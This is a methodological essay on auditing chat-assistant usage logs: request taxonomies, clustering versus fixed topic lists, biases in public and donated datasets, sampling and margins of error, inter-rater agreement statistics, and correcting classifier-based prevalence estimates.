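The Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions, which Shelby and colleagues developed at Google, addresses these problems most fully, except where agents are concerned. Its three levels, from broadest to most specific, contain six modes, 14 strategies and 57 request types. An auditor can count requests at whichever level suits the question.

| Mode | Strategies | Examples of request types |
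|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Retrieval, discovery | A direct question of fact; finding games similar to Minecraft |
| Information processing and synthesis | Clarification, distillation, analysis | An explanation; a summary; a judgement of quality |
| Procedural guidance and execution | Guidance, execution | How-to instructions; a calculation |
| Content creation and transformation | Generation, modification | Code or an email; a translation |
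| Social interaction | Sociability, shared understanding | A greeting; "Tell me more about that" |
| Meta-conversation | System management, conversation management, communicative status | Assigning a persona; background information; gibberish |

The last two modes contain 23 of the 57 types and cover most of what Frank Bold's scheme had no category for. "Hello" is labelled social etiquette, a wish to chat is social banter, and "go north" follows a convention the user and the assistant set up earlier. Text typed by a cat walking across the keyboard is labelled "uninterpretable".

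The types came mainly from reading conversations. In June 2024, three researchers coded 200 random conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, another public collection. All three read the same 50, and they split the other 150 among themselves. They then coded 200 more, and Shelby alone read another 499 to look for new types. A review of earlier research added types that were rare in the sample, such as trying to identify a half-remembered film.

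To test the result, Shelby labelled 294 new conversations from the same two collections, containing 1,247 user turns. She could give a turn several labels. Of the conversations, 56% were in English and the rest were in 20 other languages. The existing modes and strategies covered every turn.

This test was fairly easy to pass. The scheme includes "uninterpretable", "abandoned" and "self-talk", so almost any conversation fits somewhere, and the person who applied it had helped to design it. New request types would not have counted as a failure, because the test covered only the upper two levels. Even at those levels, a sample of 294 conversations could have missed rare cases that need a new mode or strategy. When a sample contains no such cases, the usual 95% upper limit on their rate is three divided by the sample size, which here is about 1%, or 10,000 conversations in a log of a million.

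Still, the test is decent evidence that the modes cover ordinary chat from 2023 and 2024. It is much weaker evidence that they cover the use of agents. The taxonomy has only one type dedicated to agents, "autonomous task completion", with the example "Order me a pizza".

### Would two people choose the same label?

Shelby and colleagues did not calculate how often different labellers agreed, explaining that the coding was exploratory and that they settled disagreements by discussion. That is a sensible way to discover categories, but an auditor who wants to count the requests in each category needs to know whether another labeller would get similar numbers.

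The paper's examples suggest that disagreements would be common. It labels "Write me a simple malware to understand" as functional content but "Write me code for a simple malware" as creative content. It labels "How does the 'ILOVEYOU' malware work?" as a direct question of fact, although its definition of an explanation request includes the similar question "how does a car engine work?" It puts "Organize this into a table" under information processing but "Convert this text into a table" under content creation.

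The malware questions and the tables each involve two different modes, so counting only at the top level would not remove the problem. Shelby and colleagues point out that "Show me data analysis with pandas" (pandas is a programming library) could be a request for code, instructions or an example, which are in three different modes.

They also leave an automated classifier for later, calling it "a separate technical challenge". Checking one against a hundred hand-checked examples of each type would require 5,700 examples, and finding them would mean reading many more messages because some types are rare.

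Shelby and colleagues' decision to label actions rather than motives is easier to defend. A computer security student and a thief may ask for simple malware in identical words. Both requests get the same label, and the subject and possible harm are left to separate layers of analysis.

However, the taxonomy has no label for advice, which is a drawback for the questions that Kuk and Harasta asked. In one conversation, a user asks whether it is possible to quit a job and retake the college entrance exam, then asks for suitable universities. The first request is a feasibility assessment, under procedural guidance, and the second is a request to rate items, under information seeking. "Is this a smart move?" would be an evaluative judgement, under information processing. All three ask for help with a decision, but they fall under three different modes. Adding up the three request types wouldn't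 give a count of requests for advice, because evaluative judgements also include questions such as "Is this source credible?"

The labels also only partly separate output constraints from background information. The label for stylistic constraints covers tone, style, format and length, while background information includes the user's preferences. The £1,200 limit in the request about moving to Leeds would therefore probably count as background information, as would the mention of a toddler. An auditor who wants to know how often the assistant ignores a budget would have to reread those messages.

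### Health in India and Brazil, counted three ways

Shelby and colleagues started by reading conversations, but in the four-country donation study, software proposed the categories. For that study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and asked them to export their whole ChatGPT history. They had GPT-4o sort the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics, then looked for topics without a list.

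For this second method, a model converted the first ten turns of each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Software sorted each country's conversations into 500 small clusters, then merged the closest ones until each country had between 36 and 53. One language model drafted names for the clusters, another checked them, and the researchers reviewed the result.

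OpenAI's list has a label for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella overstate the case when they say that a fixed list "cannot see" that health ranks first among the clusters in India and Brazil. The difference is in the size of the counts.

| How health was counted | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's health label | 4.4% or 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Health and wellness cluster | 8.0% | 9.2% |
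| Health theme, after merging similar clusters | 10.1% | 17.3% |

(The paper gives one figure for India's health label in its text and the other in a chart.)

In Brazil, OpenAI's health label covered about four-fifths as many conversations as the health cluster, but in India it covered little more than half as many. The remaining health conversations may have gone under broad labels such as "specific info", which covered 19.7% of conversations in India. The clusters could also be too large, since the software assigned some leftover conversations to the most similar cluster. To find out, someone would have to read conversations on which the two methods disagree.

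Health is a common use in both India and Brazil, but whether it ranks first depends on how finely the other subjects are divided. In India, programming (7.7%) and front-end development (3.8%) are separate clusters that would outrank health if combined. When the researchers merged the clusters into ten themes, programming and technology led in India with 21.0%, and health was fourth. In Brazil, health came second, just behind content creation.

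The clustering did better at finding subjects that have no label in OpenAI's list of 24 topics. Religious queries were 3.0% of conversations in Pakistan, and a cluster for religion, literature and philosophy was 5.5% in Nigeria. Questions about earning money online made up about 5% in India and Pakistan.

They would also have had little reason to suspect a gap, because only 1.4% of conversations across the four countries fell under "other", well below Shah and colleagues' 5% warning level. But "other" can stay almost empty even when a subject has no label of its own, because those conversations can fall under a broad label such as "specific info".

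### Fixed or discovered categories

Fixed labels let researchers compare studies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reused OpenAI's topics, so they could show that technical help made up 8.5% of their participants' conversations, compared with 14.0% of ChatGPT messages worldwide. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI labelled messages and they labelled conversations. They could also show how unusual WildChat's Indian users are, which matters because many studies rely on that collection.

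Their clusters can't support such comparisons even among the four countries, because the software built each country's set separately. Pakistan has a cluster for religious queries, while Nigeria's also covers literature and philosophy, so the figures don't show which country's users asked more about religion. The researchers tried to get round this with the ten themes, which they made by matching keywords in the cluster names, but they acknowledge that some names fitted more than one theme.

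Shelby and colleagues object that categories generated from a single log are brittle because they describe that log and need rebuilding for the next one. The prominence of online earning is an example, since the participants already did paid tasks online. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recognise the problem but think recruitment can't fully explain the pattern, because it did not appear in Brazil or Nigeria. Their Brazilian results weaken this argument, since online earning made up 3.9% of all conversations there and 10.2% of those about work.

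A fair objection to a fixed list is that it carries the blind spots of whoever wrote it. OpenAI's topics have to suit hundreds of millions of people, so a label can be too general to show a subject that matters in Pakistan. Careful reading by hand reduces this risk without removing it. The Google taxonomy also depends on two public collections and mostly English-language research.

An auditor can use clustering to find categories and fixed definitions to count them. If clustering finds a group of religious questions, the auditor writes a definition of a religious question, with examples and borderline cases, and has the classifier apply it to every log. The auditor can then ignore the cluster's percentage. Clustering the conversations inside the largest fixed labels first also makes sense, because a missing subject is most likely to be there.

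### A common core with room for more

For a general-purpose assistant, a workable scheme starts with a core small enough for people to check thoroughly. Seven request labels would be enough: information, how-to, advice, task, conversation, other and unclear. "Conversation" covers greetings, chat and moves in a game. Checking a hundred examples of each label would mean checking 700, about an eighth of the 5,700 needed for the 57 types. The core also records who wrote the message, the topic, any stated facts and any output constraints.

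The auditor can then add more detailed labels for particular domains. Legal labels might record the deadline and the stage of the dispute, and coding labels the error message and the software version. Shelby and colleagues intend their taxonomy as a base for such additions, and some of their request types would fit well under the core labels. "Task", for instance, could divide into generating, editing and translating. Each detailed label should belong to only one core label, so that the auditor can always combine the detailed counts into figures that are comparable across the whole service.

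Here is how the scheme would record an invented message: "Hi! I'm a nurse and this is my new contract. Can they hold me to six months' notice? Write my manager a polite reply, under 100 words."

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Written by | A person |
| Requests | Task (main), advice, conversation |
| Stated facts | The user is a nurse |
| Material to work on | The contract |
| Output constraints | Polite and under 100 words, both for the reply |
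| Employment layer | Notice period: six months. Signed already: not stated |

Because a message can have several labels, the shares will add up to more than 100%. The auditor should report the percentage of messages that contain each kind of request. For comparison with single-label studies, the auditor should also report the percentage of messages in which each kind is the main request.

"Other" and "unclear" need to be separate labels. Labellers use "other" for requests they understand but can't place, which point to gaps in the scheme, and "unclear" for messages they can't interpret, where more context might help. In the four-country study, "unclear" accounted for 8.4% of conversations, six times as many as "other".

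Someone should read a sample of conversations from "other" every month, and another from the largest labels. If all of Pakistan's religious queries, 3.0% of its conversations, had been among the 16.2% labeled "specific info", a person reading 50 conversations with that label would have found about nine religious queries. When a new label is added, the classifier also has to apply it to earlier months. Otherwise, religious questions would seem to jump from nothing to 3% in the month the label was added.

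## Choosing the logs, the sample and the unit to label

The same definition of advice gives different rates in different logs. Baek and colleagues ran one filter on three public collections and found advice requests in 0.60% of English first messages in WildChat, 1.61% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.93% in ShareChat. Their overall rate was as low as 0.93% because WildChat supplied 69% of the messages. Weighting the three collections equally would have given about 1.4%.

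Auditors who work for a provider can sample the provider's logs. Outsiders have to use the shares that providers publish, public collections, or histories that users donate, and each source leaves out different people.

| Log | Who is in it | Who is missing | Who can re-analyse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Signals | Adults with personal ChatGPT accounts | Business accounts, under-18s, people who opted out of model training, banned users | Anyone, but only the published shares |
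| WildChat | People who got free access to ChatGPT by agreeing to share their conversations | People who used ChatGPT's own site or wouldn't share | Anyone, including the text |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a site for comparing models | People with no interest in comparing models | Anyone, including the text |
| ShareChat | People who made conversations with five assistants public | People who kept theirs private | Anyone, including the text |
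| Four-country donations | 1,252 paid online workers | People outside that workforce, or unwilling to hand over their history | Anyone for the labels, academics on application for some of the text |

### What each log leaves out

OpenAI's Signals has the broadest coverage and now runs from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that an earlier release left out deleted conversations and everything from deactivated or banned accounts. That is a serious gap for studying misuse, because many of the users OpenAI caught are missing from the data. Deletions could also lower the shares of sensitive subjects such as health, if people delete those conversations more often. An auditor with access to the full log should include banned accounts, at least when counting misuse.

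WildChat offered free use of ChatGPT on its own website to people who agreed to share their conversations anonymously for research. The original release has over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one has about 4.8 million. About a quarter of the original conversations used GPT-4, which most people then had to pay for, so the site would have appealed to enthusiasts who wanted it free. Visitors also knew researchers would see what they typed, and may have held back.

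Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think WildChat's site attracted technically minded people, because WildChat has four to seven times as much programming as their donated histories. That ratio may not hold outside their four countries. Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, reports that The Washington Post classified only 7% of 458 WildChat queries as coding, 21% as creative writing and role-play, and 18% as homework help. The methods differed, but a collection can evidently have far too much programming from one country and much less from another.

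LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare models. Some of its messages are probably riddles or trick questions from people who didn't need the answer, so counting them as needs would be a mistake. Baek and colleagues found that advice requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M tended to be shorter than those in WildChat and to disclose less about the user's situation.

ShareChat consists of conversations that users published through share links. People presumably share answers that impressed or amused them more often than dull or private ones. The collection covers five assistants unevenly. After Baek and colleagues filtered it, 56,078 English first messages remained from ChatGPT conversations and only 665 from Claude conversations.

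These collections are useful for trying out a codebook because anyone can read the messages and check the labels. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied OpenAI's prompts to WildChat's Australian messages. The resulting shares describe Australians who visited WildChat's website, and ChatGPT's other Australian users may be quite different.

Donated histories contain everything a person has kept over several years, along with their self-reported age and gender, but few people will donate them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants were mostly men, and many were students. Work made up 18.5% of the Indian participants' conversations, compared with 27% of ChatGPT messages worldwide in OpenAI's 2025 study, and the researchers attribute the gap to who took part. They also describe a US study in which 82 adults donated 48,495 conversations. The average of 591 each is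 nearly four times that in their own study, so the 82 were probably unusually keen users.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella decided against publishing the conversations, because life events described over several years can identify someone even without a name. They released the labels with each participant's age, gender and country. Academics can apply for part of the text, under an agreement that forbids commercial use. A consultancy could therefore recalculate the study's percentages but couldn't check whether the classifier labelled the conversations correctly.

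### Messages, conversations and users

A message often makes no sense without the ones before it, but a conversation can contain several unrelated requests, since some people use a single conversation for everything. As a compromise, OpenAI labels individual messages but shows the classifier up to ten earlier messages, each cut to 5,000 characters.

Ten messages are only about five exchanges. If a user mentions her mother's warfarin at the start and asks about ibuprofen twenty messages later, the classifier's input will not include the warfarin, and it may label the question as a general one about painkillers. The character limit can also remove the request when someone pastes a long contract and types the question underneath. An auditor could reduce both problems with little effort by always including the conversation's first message and by keeping the beginning and end of long messages.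 Labelling only opening messages would take even less effort, but would have missed nearly a third of the guidance requests in Mohseni and Spanakis's legal conversations.

The choice of unit may have changed one of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's findings. In an early version of their paper, they labelled each conversation as a whole and found that the share labelled Doing rose from below 20% in early 2023 to between 30% and 35% in late 2025. In the later version, they labelled each user message, with the previous five turns as context, and gave the conversation its most common label. The Doing share in the same conversations was then roughly flat. They also changed the model and the definition of Expressing and added an "Other" label, so we can't tell from the published results how much of the difference came from the unit. Labelling a few hundred conversations both ways, with the same model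 and definitions, would give a good idea of the unit's effect.

Labeling a conversation by its most common type of request also hides rarer ones, such as one question about resigning after six edits to a CV. An auditor looking for unmet needs or misuse should record whether any message contains the type of request being studied.

Heavy users complicate all of this. Here are four invented users of one assistant.

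| User | Messages | Messages seeking advice | Share of own messages | Conversations | Conversations with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 180 | 9 | 5% | 34 | 6 |
| Tenant | 10 | 6 | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| Patient | 6 | 3 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Student | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 19 | | 40 | 12 |

Advice makes up 9.5% of messages and appears in 30% of conversations. The average user seeks it in 35% of their messages, and every user has sought it at least once. All four figures are correct, but the first almost entirely reflects the developer's usage, because the developer sent 90% of the messages.

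In real logs, too, some people contribute many more conversations than others. In the donation study, participants had a mean of 162 conversations and a median of 60. The 530 people with at least 30 conversations spread over a year or more were 42% of participants but supplied 78% of the classified conversations.

The sampling method can also shift the balance between long and short conversations. For its 2025 study, OpenAI drew conversations at random and then picked one message from each. For Signals it draws messages directly, so a conversation with 100 messages has 100 times the weight of one with a single message. OpenAI acknowledges that this changes some shares, so some differences between the 2025 figures and later ones from Signals may reflect the sampling method rather than a change in behaviour.

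The share of messages is a suitable measure for questions about the assistant's workload, such as how much of what it writes is advice. For unmet needs, the number of people usually matters more. The natural way to count them is to include anyone with at least one relevant message, but this magnifies classification errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 1% of messages as seeking advice, and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 200 messages and never asks for advice still has an 87% chance of being counted as an advice-seeker. Requiring two or three labelled messages, or having a person check one labelled message for each counted user, would reduce these false positives.

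With user identifiers, an auditor can also tell whether a change in usage comes from existing users behaving differently or from new users arriving. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 participants' first three active months with their last three and found that Doing fell by 3.0 percentage points and Asking by 10.6. The public collections don't track users like this. WildChat has hashed IP addresses, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) kept one conversation per address in its sample of 5,000. This limits the influence of heavy users, but a whole university may share an address and one person may use several.

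### How large a sample?

For a simple random sample of *n* messages with a share *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 35% of 500 messages seek advice, that gives

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 500) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 percentage points either way, so the share in the whole log is probably between 31% and 39%. Halving the margin takes four times as many messages. The size of the log hardly matters, and 500 messages are about as informative for a log of a billion as for a log of 100,000.

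The formula accounts only for random sampling error. If the classifier systematically mistakes how-to questions for advice, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that bias.

It also assumes that the messages are independent, which they aren't when many come from the same people. To account for this, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella resampled users, with all their conversations, 5,000 times and measured how much the results varied. Among their Indian participants, coursework's share of conversations was 8.2 points higher for women than for men, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 15.0. If all 88,958 Indian conversations had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 0.7 points instead of more than 6 (assuming women supplied conversations in proportion to their numbers). For this comparison, the effective sample size is closer to 557 people than to 88,958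 conversations.

An auditor can avoid much of the problem by drawing users at random and then one message from each. This estimates the average user's share (35% in the invented example), not the share of messages. The sample should also cover a whole year where possible, since homework requests follow the school calendar.

### Finding a rare category without inflating it

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare requests. If 2.78% of conversations seek advice, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 28, too few to reveal much about what people want. Auditors therefore often build an enriched sample by adding conversations from those flagged by a screen, such as a keyword search or a cheap model.

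Suppose a log holds 100,000 conversations and the screen flags 2% of them. Of the flagged conversations, 90% seek advice, as do 1% of the rest. The true prevalence is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0278

or 2.78%. Now the auditor reads 500 conversations from each group.

| Group | In the log | Read | Seeking advice | Each one represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 450 | 4 | 1,800 |
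| Not flagged | 98,000 | 500 | 5 | 196 | 980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 455 | | 2,780 |

In the sample, 455 of 1,000 conversations seek advice. Reporting 45.5% as the prevalence would overstate it by a factor of about 16. Weighting each sampled conversation by the number of conversations it represents gives an estimate of 2.78%. The weighting also shows that the screen missed 980 of the 2,780 conversations that seek advice, or 35%, even though 90% of those it flagged did seek advice.

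The weighted estimate depends heavily on the five unflagged conversations. If a labeller wrongly adds one more to them, the estimate rises by about 0.2 points, whereas a wrong label in the flagged group changes it by 0.004. Two people should therefore read every unflagged conversation that the classifier marks as seeking advice, and many of those it doesn't.

Splitting the reading equally between flagged conversations and the rest yields many examples but barely improves the estimate of prevalence. The margin of error is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.0 points for a simple random sample of 1,000. Reading 100 flagged conversations and 900 others would cut the margin to about 0.65 points and still yield around 99 examples. Auditors should take more from the flagged group if they mainly want to read what people ask, and more from the rest if they have to publish a percentage.

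This works only if the auditor records how many conversations the screen flagged and how many each group contributed to the sample. Without those numbers, nobody can use a published collection that over-represents a subject to estimate how common that subject is.

OpenAI corrects for a milder version of the problem. Its systems have recorded messages for sampling at different rates over time, so it weights each message to give every day its true share of the month's messages. No weight exceeds 1.5, and the effect is minor.

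### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's researchers did not read the messages behind Signals. A program removes personal details, another step separates the text from the account, and a model assigns the labels. OpenAI publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups, according to its launch report for Signals (OpenAI, 2026). Signals also merges rare work activities into an "other" category. In the 2025 study, researchers could match usage to outside data about users only in a restricted system that reported results for groups of at least 100 people, according to United Nations University.

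OpenAI then adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out from the published figures whether a particular message was in the data. Its published formulas imply noise of a few messages per count. In a monthly sample of 100,000, that has less effect than rounding to a tenth of a percentage point, but it could matter for an uncommon topic in a small US state.

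The lack of access to the text is a much bigger obstacle for an auditor. An auditor who suspects that the classifier mislabels requests for advice can't read 50 of them to check. OpenAI compared its classifier's labels with people's judgements on WildChat conversations, because those users had agreed to share them. This measures the classifier's accuracy on messages from visitors to WildChat's site, and its accuracy on messages from ChatGPT's own users could be higher or lower.

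Outsiders also can't apply a different codebook, for instance to split Asking into information and advice. They can't convert message shares into numbers of people, because the released tables have no user identifiers. An urgent need shared by 60 people in one town could be missing from every table.

These restrictions protect people who never agreed to let a stranger read about their illness or marriage, so publishing the logs is not a reasonable remedy. A provider could instead run classifier prompts submitted by outsiders and return only the totals. Outsiders could then split the Asking category in two, but they couldn't check the labels. To allow that check, the provider could ask a random sample of users to let an independent labeller read a few of their messages. Those who agreed would differ from those who refused, but they would at least be users of the assistant under audit.

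## Running the classifier and checking its labels

An auditor who can read the messages should check a model's labels before publishing any counts. Nobody did so for Frank Bold's queries. Mohseni and Spanakis checked theirs and published enough detail for others to follow the procedure and see where it can go wrong.

Before a model labels anything, two people separately label the same small sample, and the auditor revises the codebook until they mostly agree.

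### Piloting the codebook

Anthropic ran two pilots before measuring how often people turn to Claude for emotional support or company. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), human annotators labelled some WildChat conversations, and the researchers then revised the definitions and prompts until more than 80% of Claude's labels matched the human ones.

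Anthropic changed the scheme a good deal after the pilots. The first sample contained many requests for content such as advertisements for coaching businesses, which have little to do with anyone's feelings, so Anthropic added a question to screen out content creation. It merged psychotherapy with counselling because Claude's labels for the two overlapped. It also allowed several labels per conversation, since someone describing a bad time at work might want advice about a colleague, career coaching and help with burnout.

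Checking by hand can also show that a label doesn't work. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two authors judged whether the assistant had completed the user's task in 300 WildChat conversations. They agreed on only 62%. Many disagreements were over conversations in which the user typed "Hi" and the assistant asked what it could do, which only one author counted as completed. GPT-4o mini matched one author on 52% of labels and the other on 39%. The authors concluded that the model was mostly detecting whether the user had a concrete task. A better model would not have helped much, because the definition had no rule for conversations without a task.

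### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time, and they will agree often if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

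Mohseni and Spanakis had two reviewers check 200 conversations. They agreed on whether the user sought legal guidance in 96.5% of cases. About 42% of the conversations did seek guidance, so by chance the reviewers would both say yes in 0.42 × 0.42 of cases and both say no in 0.58 × 0.58:

*p*ₑ = 0.176 + 0.336 ≈ 0.513

κ = (0.965 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513) ≈ 0.93

That matches the published figure of .927. For the legal topic, the reviewers agreed almost as often, in 94.9% of cases, but kappa was only .561.

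The topic figure is so much lower because it measures agreement on a different kind of question. The reviewers recorded whether the model's topic was correct, and 94% of their judgements were "correct". Two people who each said "correct" 94% of the time at random would agree in 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of cases. That leaves only 11.3 points of possible agreement beyond chance, and the reviewers achieved 6.2 of them:

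κ = (0.949 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.55

(The remaining difference from .561 comes from rounding the 94%.)

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low value reflects real disagreement about which labels were wrong, though some treat the paradox as a defect. These figures imply that, out of every 1,000 topic labels, both reviewers accepted about 915, both rejected about 35, and they split over 51. When at least one reviewer thought a label was wrong, the other agreed only about 40% of the time. This disagreement matters because an auditor needs to find the wrong labels.

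Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. On the legal topics it would be about .94. *AROMA* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, prefers AC1 for labels where one category covers about 83% of cases, and calls kappa inappropriate for such data. One pair of labellers in that study agreed on 81.2% of the segments, for an AC1 of .740 and a kappa of .333. Yet a labeller who gave every segment the common label without reading it would have been right about 83% of the time, so the low kappa seems a fair warning about how little the raw agreement shows. A small table counting how often the labellers chose each combination of labels would be more informative than either coefficient.

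### How much agreement is enough?

Anthropic's 80% rule uses raw agreement. In Anthropic's final check, three people labelled 11 conversations, discussed their disagreements, and then independently labelled a total of 100. Claude's labels matched theirs 93.9% of the time for content creation, 84.3% for the type of emotional conversation, and 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back against the user.

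These figures are hard to interpret because the appendix doesn't say how common each label was. If Claude pushed back in one conversation in ten, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 90%. The study's main finding was that 2.9% of conversations were affective, meaning that people sought emotional or personal engagement. On a random sample, a classifier that labeled no conversations affective would score 97.1% and pass the 80% rule.

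OpenAI's classifiers did well on some labels and badly on others. *What the Methodology Really Tells Us*, a critique on the website Thoughtful Technologist, reports that Chatterji and colleagues tested them on 149 items from WildChat. The human labellers agreed with each other only moderately on topics (κ = .46) and hardly at all on interaction quality (κ = .13). Other secondary accounts put the classifiers' agreement with people at .83 for whether a message was work-related and .14 for interaction quality.

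The critique also tried the published prompts on a few invented messages. The classifier labeled a question about how to make an email look more professional as Asking, though the user may well have wanted a rewritten email. It gave the label non-work to a conversation that was all about work but ended in a casual remark. The critique calls this misleading, but the classifier labels individual messages rather than whole conversations, and whether "thanks" counts as work depends on how the codebook defines work.

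Other studies of chatbot conversations report a similar range. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) labels what users of AI companions are going through and how the chatbots respond. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) labels messages as collaborative or directive, and balances its test sample so that easy agreement on a common label can't inflate the result. The table gives kappas, and the figure for people in *Rating the Pitch* is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers.

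| Source | Label | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues (secondary accounts) | Work-related or not | Not reported | .83 |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Work, coursework or personal | One labeller | .82 |
| Shah and colleagues | Five kinds of intent | .76 | .72 |
| *When Chatbots Accommodate* | User's state and chatbot's response | .66 | .59 and .70 |
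| Baek and colleagues | Seven topics | .72 | .61 |
| Baek and colleagues | 25 topics | .70 | .55 and .57 |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Asking, Doing or Expressing | One labeller | .55 |
| *Rating the Pitch* | Collaborative or directive | .51 | .20 to .40 |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Task completed or not | .25 | .12 and .29 |
| Chatterji and colleagues (secondary accounts) | Interaction quality | .13 | .14 |

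Kappa depends on the mix of labels, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences make sense, because people and models do best when the evidence is in the message and worst when they have to judge how a conversation went for someone they can't ask. When people agree with each other at a kappa of only .13, the auditor can't meaningfully test a model against their labels and should drop or rewrite the label.

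In Baek and colleagues' two rows, agreement between the two people barely changed when the number of topics rose from seven to 25, but the model's agreement with them fell from .61 to about .56. People who agree on a fine distinction may be relying on something that the written definitions leave out.

No cut-off suits every purpose. A more useful test is whether the finding survives when the auditor recalculates it from each person's labels separately.

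### Running the model

Once the definitions are fixed, the codebook becomes the model's prompt. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) took the simplest approach. The researchers developed a codebook by reading messages, then gave GPT-4o the list of codes and asked it to give each message one label and explain its reasoning. They compared the model's labels with human labels on 100 messages per category and got kappas between .75 and .91. They also recorded the exact model version and the date they used it, which anyone repeating the work will need.

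Anthropic's prompts include two precautions worth copying. A program shuffles the list of categories before Claude classifies each conversation, so that no category is favored because it always comes first. Anthropic also instructs Claude to assume neither good nor bad faith and not to avoid harmful or sensitive topics. Without such an instruction, a model might label a disturbing conversation too vaguely to be useful in an audit.

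The same model can label the same message differently on different runs, as *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification* (2023) warned. Shah and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4 label 124 conversations five times. The five sets of labels agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of .85, higher than the .76 between two people. Shah and colleagues counted this in GPT-4's favour, and it does show that GPT-4 was consistent. But repeated runs can't replace a comparison with people, because a model that misapplies a definition the same way every time will also score well.

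### Testing on a held-out gold set

Researchers revise a codebook until it works on the messages they have, so those messages can't fairly test it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) used one set of conversations to refine its classifier and a second set to test it. Two reviewers labelled the second set without seeing the model's answers. The model's agreement with their consensus was .743 and was almost the same on both sets, which is good evidence that the researchers hadn't tailored the prompt to the first set.

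The study also suggests that the remaining disagreements reflect real ambiguity and not systematic error. That doesn't follow from agreement with a consensus, which can make a model look better than it is. In *AROMA*, two people labelled 100 segments by the kind of help involved, and a model's kappa was .686 with one of them and .587 with the other. Its kappa with their consensus was higher, at .734, but that figure covers only the 79 segments on which the two people had agreed, so it leaves out the hard cases.

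Mohseni and Spanakis used GPT-5.6 Terra to screen WildChat and took 2,122 conversations from it, about half of which Terra had marked as legal. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to label all of them, producing the silver labels. They set aside 200 conversations for people to check and used the other 1,922 to train and tune smaller classifiers, including ModernBERT-large. Small classifiers can run on an ordinary computer and process a large log quickly. The researchers ran the classifiers on the 200 conversations only after finalizing every setting.

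The two reviewers discussed the 14 conversations where they disagreed on at least one label. After that, 84 of the 200 conversations counted as seeking guidance.

| | Sought guidance | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large flagged it | 79 | 26 |
| ModernBERT-large did not | 5 | 90 |
| Total | 84 | 116 |

From the table, sensitivity (the share of true cases that the classifier finds) is 79/84 = .940, and specificity (the share of other cases that it correctly excludes) is 90/116 = .776. A much simpler classifier, which relies on which words and letter sequences appear, classified 168 of the 200 conversations correctly, one fewer than ModernBERT-large, so an auditor may as well try the simpler method first.

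A weakness in the gold set affects all of these numbers. The reviewers saw Sol's label before giving their own opinion, and people tend to accept an answer they have already been shown, an effect known as anchoring. Mohseni and Spanakis acknowledge this. Their kappa of .927 is well above every figure in the earlier table. A yes-or-no question about legal guidance may be easier than sorting messages into five intents, but anchoring would also raise the kappa. Having a third person label 50 of the conversations blind would give some idea of how much.

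People checked only whether each conversation sought guidance and what its main topic was. Nobody checked Sol's labels for when the user first asked for guidance (after the opening message in 31.4% of the 972 guidance conversations) or for additional topics (25.3% had more than one topic). Any estimate of how much an auditor misses by reading only opening messages depends on the 31.4% figure, so it is less certain than it looks.

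ModernBERT-large chose the right main topic for 64 of the 84 guidance conversations. It could give only one topic per conversation, so some of the 20 answers counted as errors may have matched a conversation's other topic. Five topics had five examples or fewer in the gold set, and two had none. Neither reviewer had a legal background, so a lawyer might have chosen different topics.

Sol rated its uncertainty as medium or high for 20.7% of the conversations it labelled as seeking guidance and 7.6% of the rest. It would make sense for people to read the conversations with these ratings first. Nobody has tested whether Sol is wrong more often on them, but comparing its labels with the gold set could show this without any new labelling.

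### Correcting the totals

A classifier's count includes its false alarms and leaves out what it missed. If *p* is the true prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the share it flags is

*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

The first part is the true cases it finds, and the second is the other cases it flags by mistake. Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

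In the gold set, ModernBERT-large flagged 105 of 200 conversations (52.5%). The formula gives (0.525 + 0.776 − 1) / (0.940 + 0.776 − 1) = 0.42. This necessarily equals the true share because the error rates come from the same conversations.

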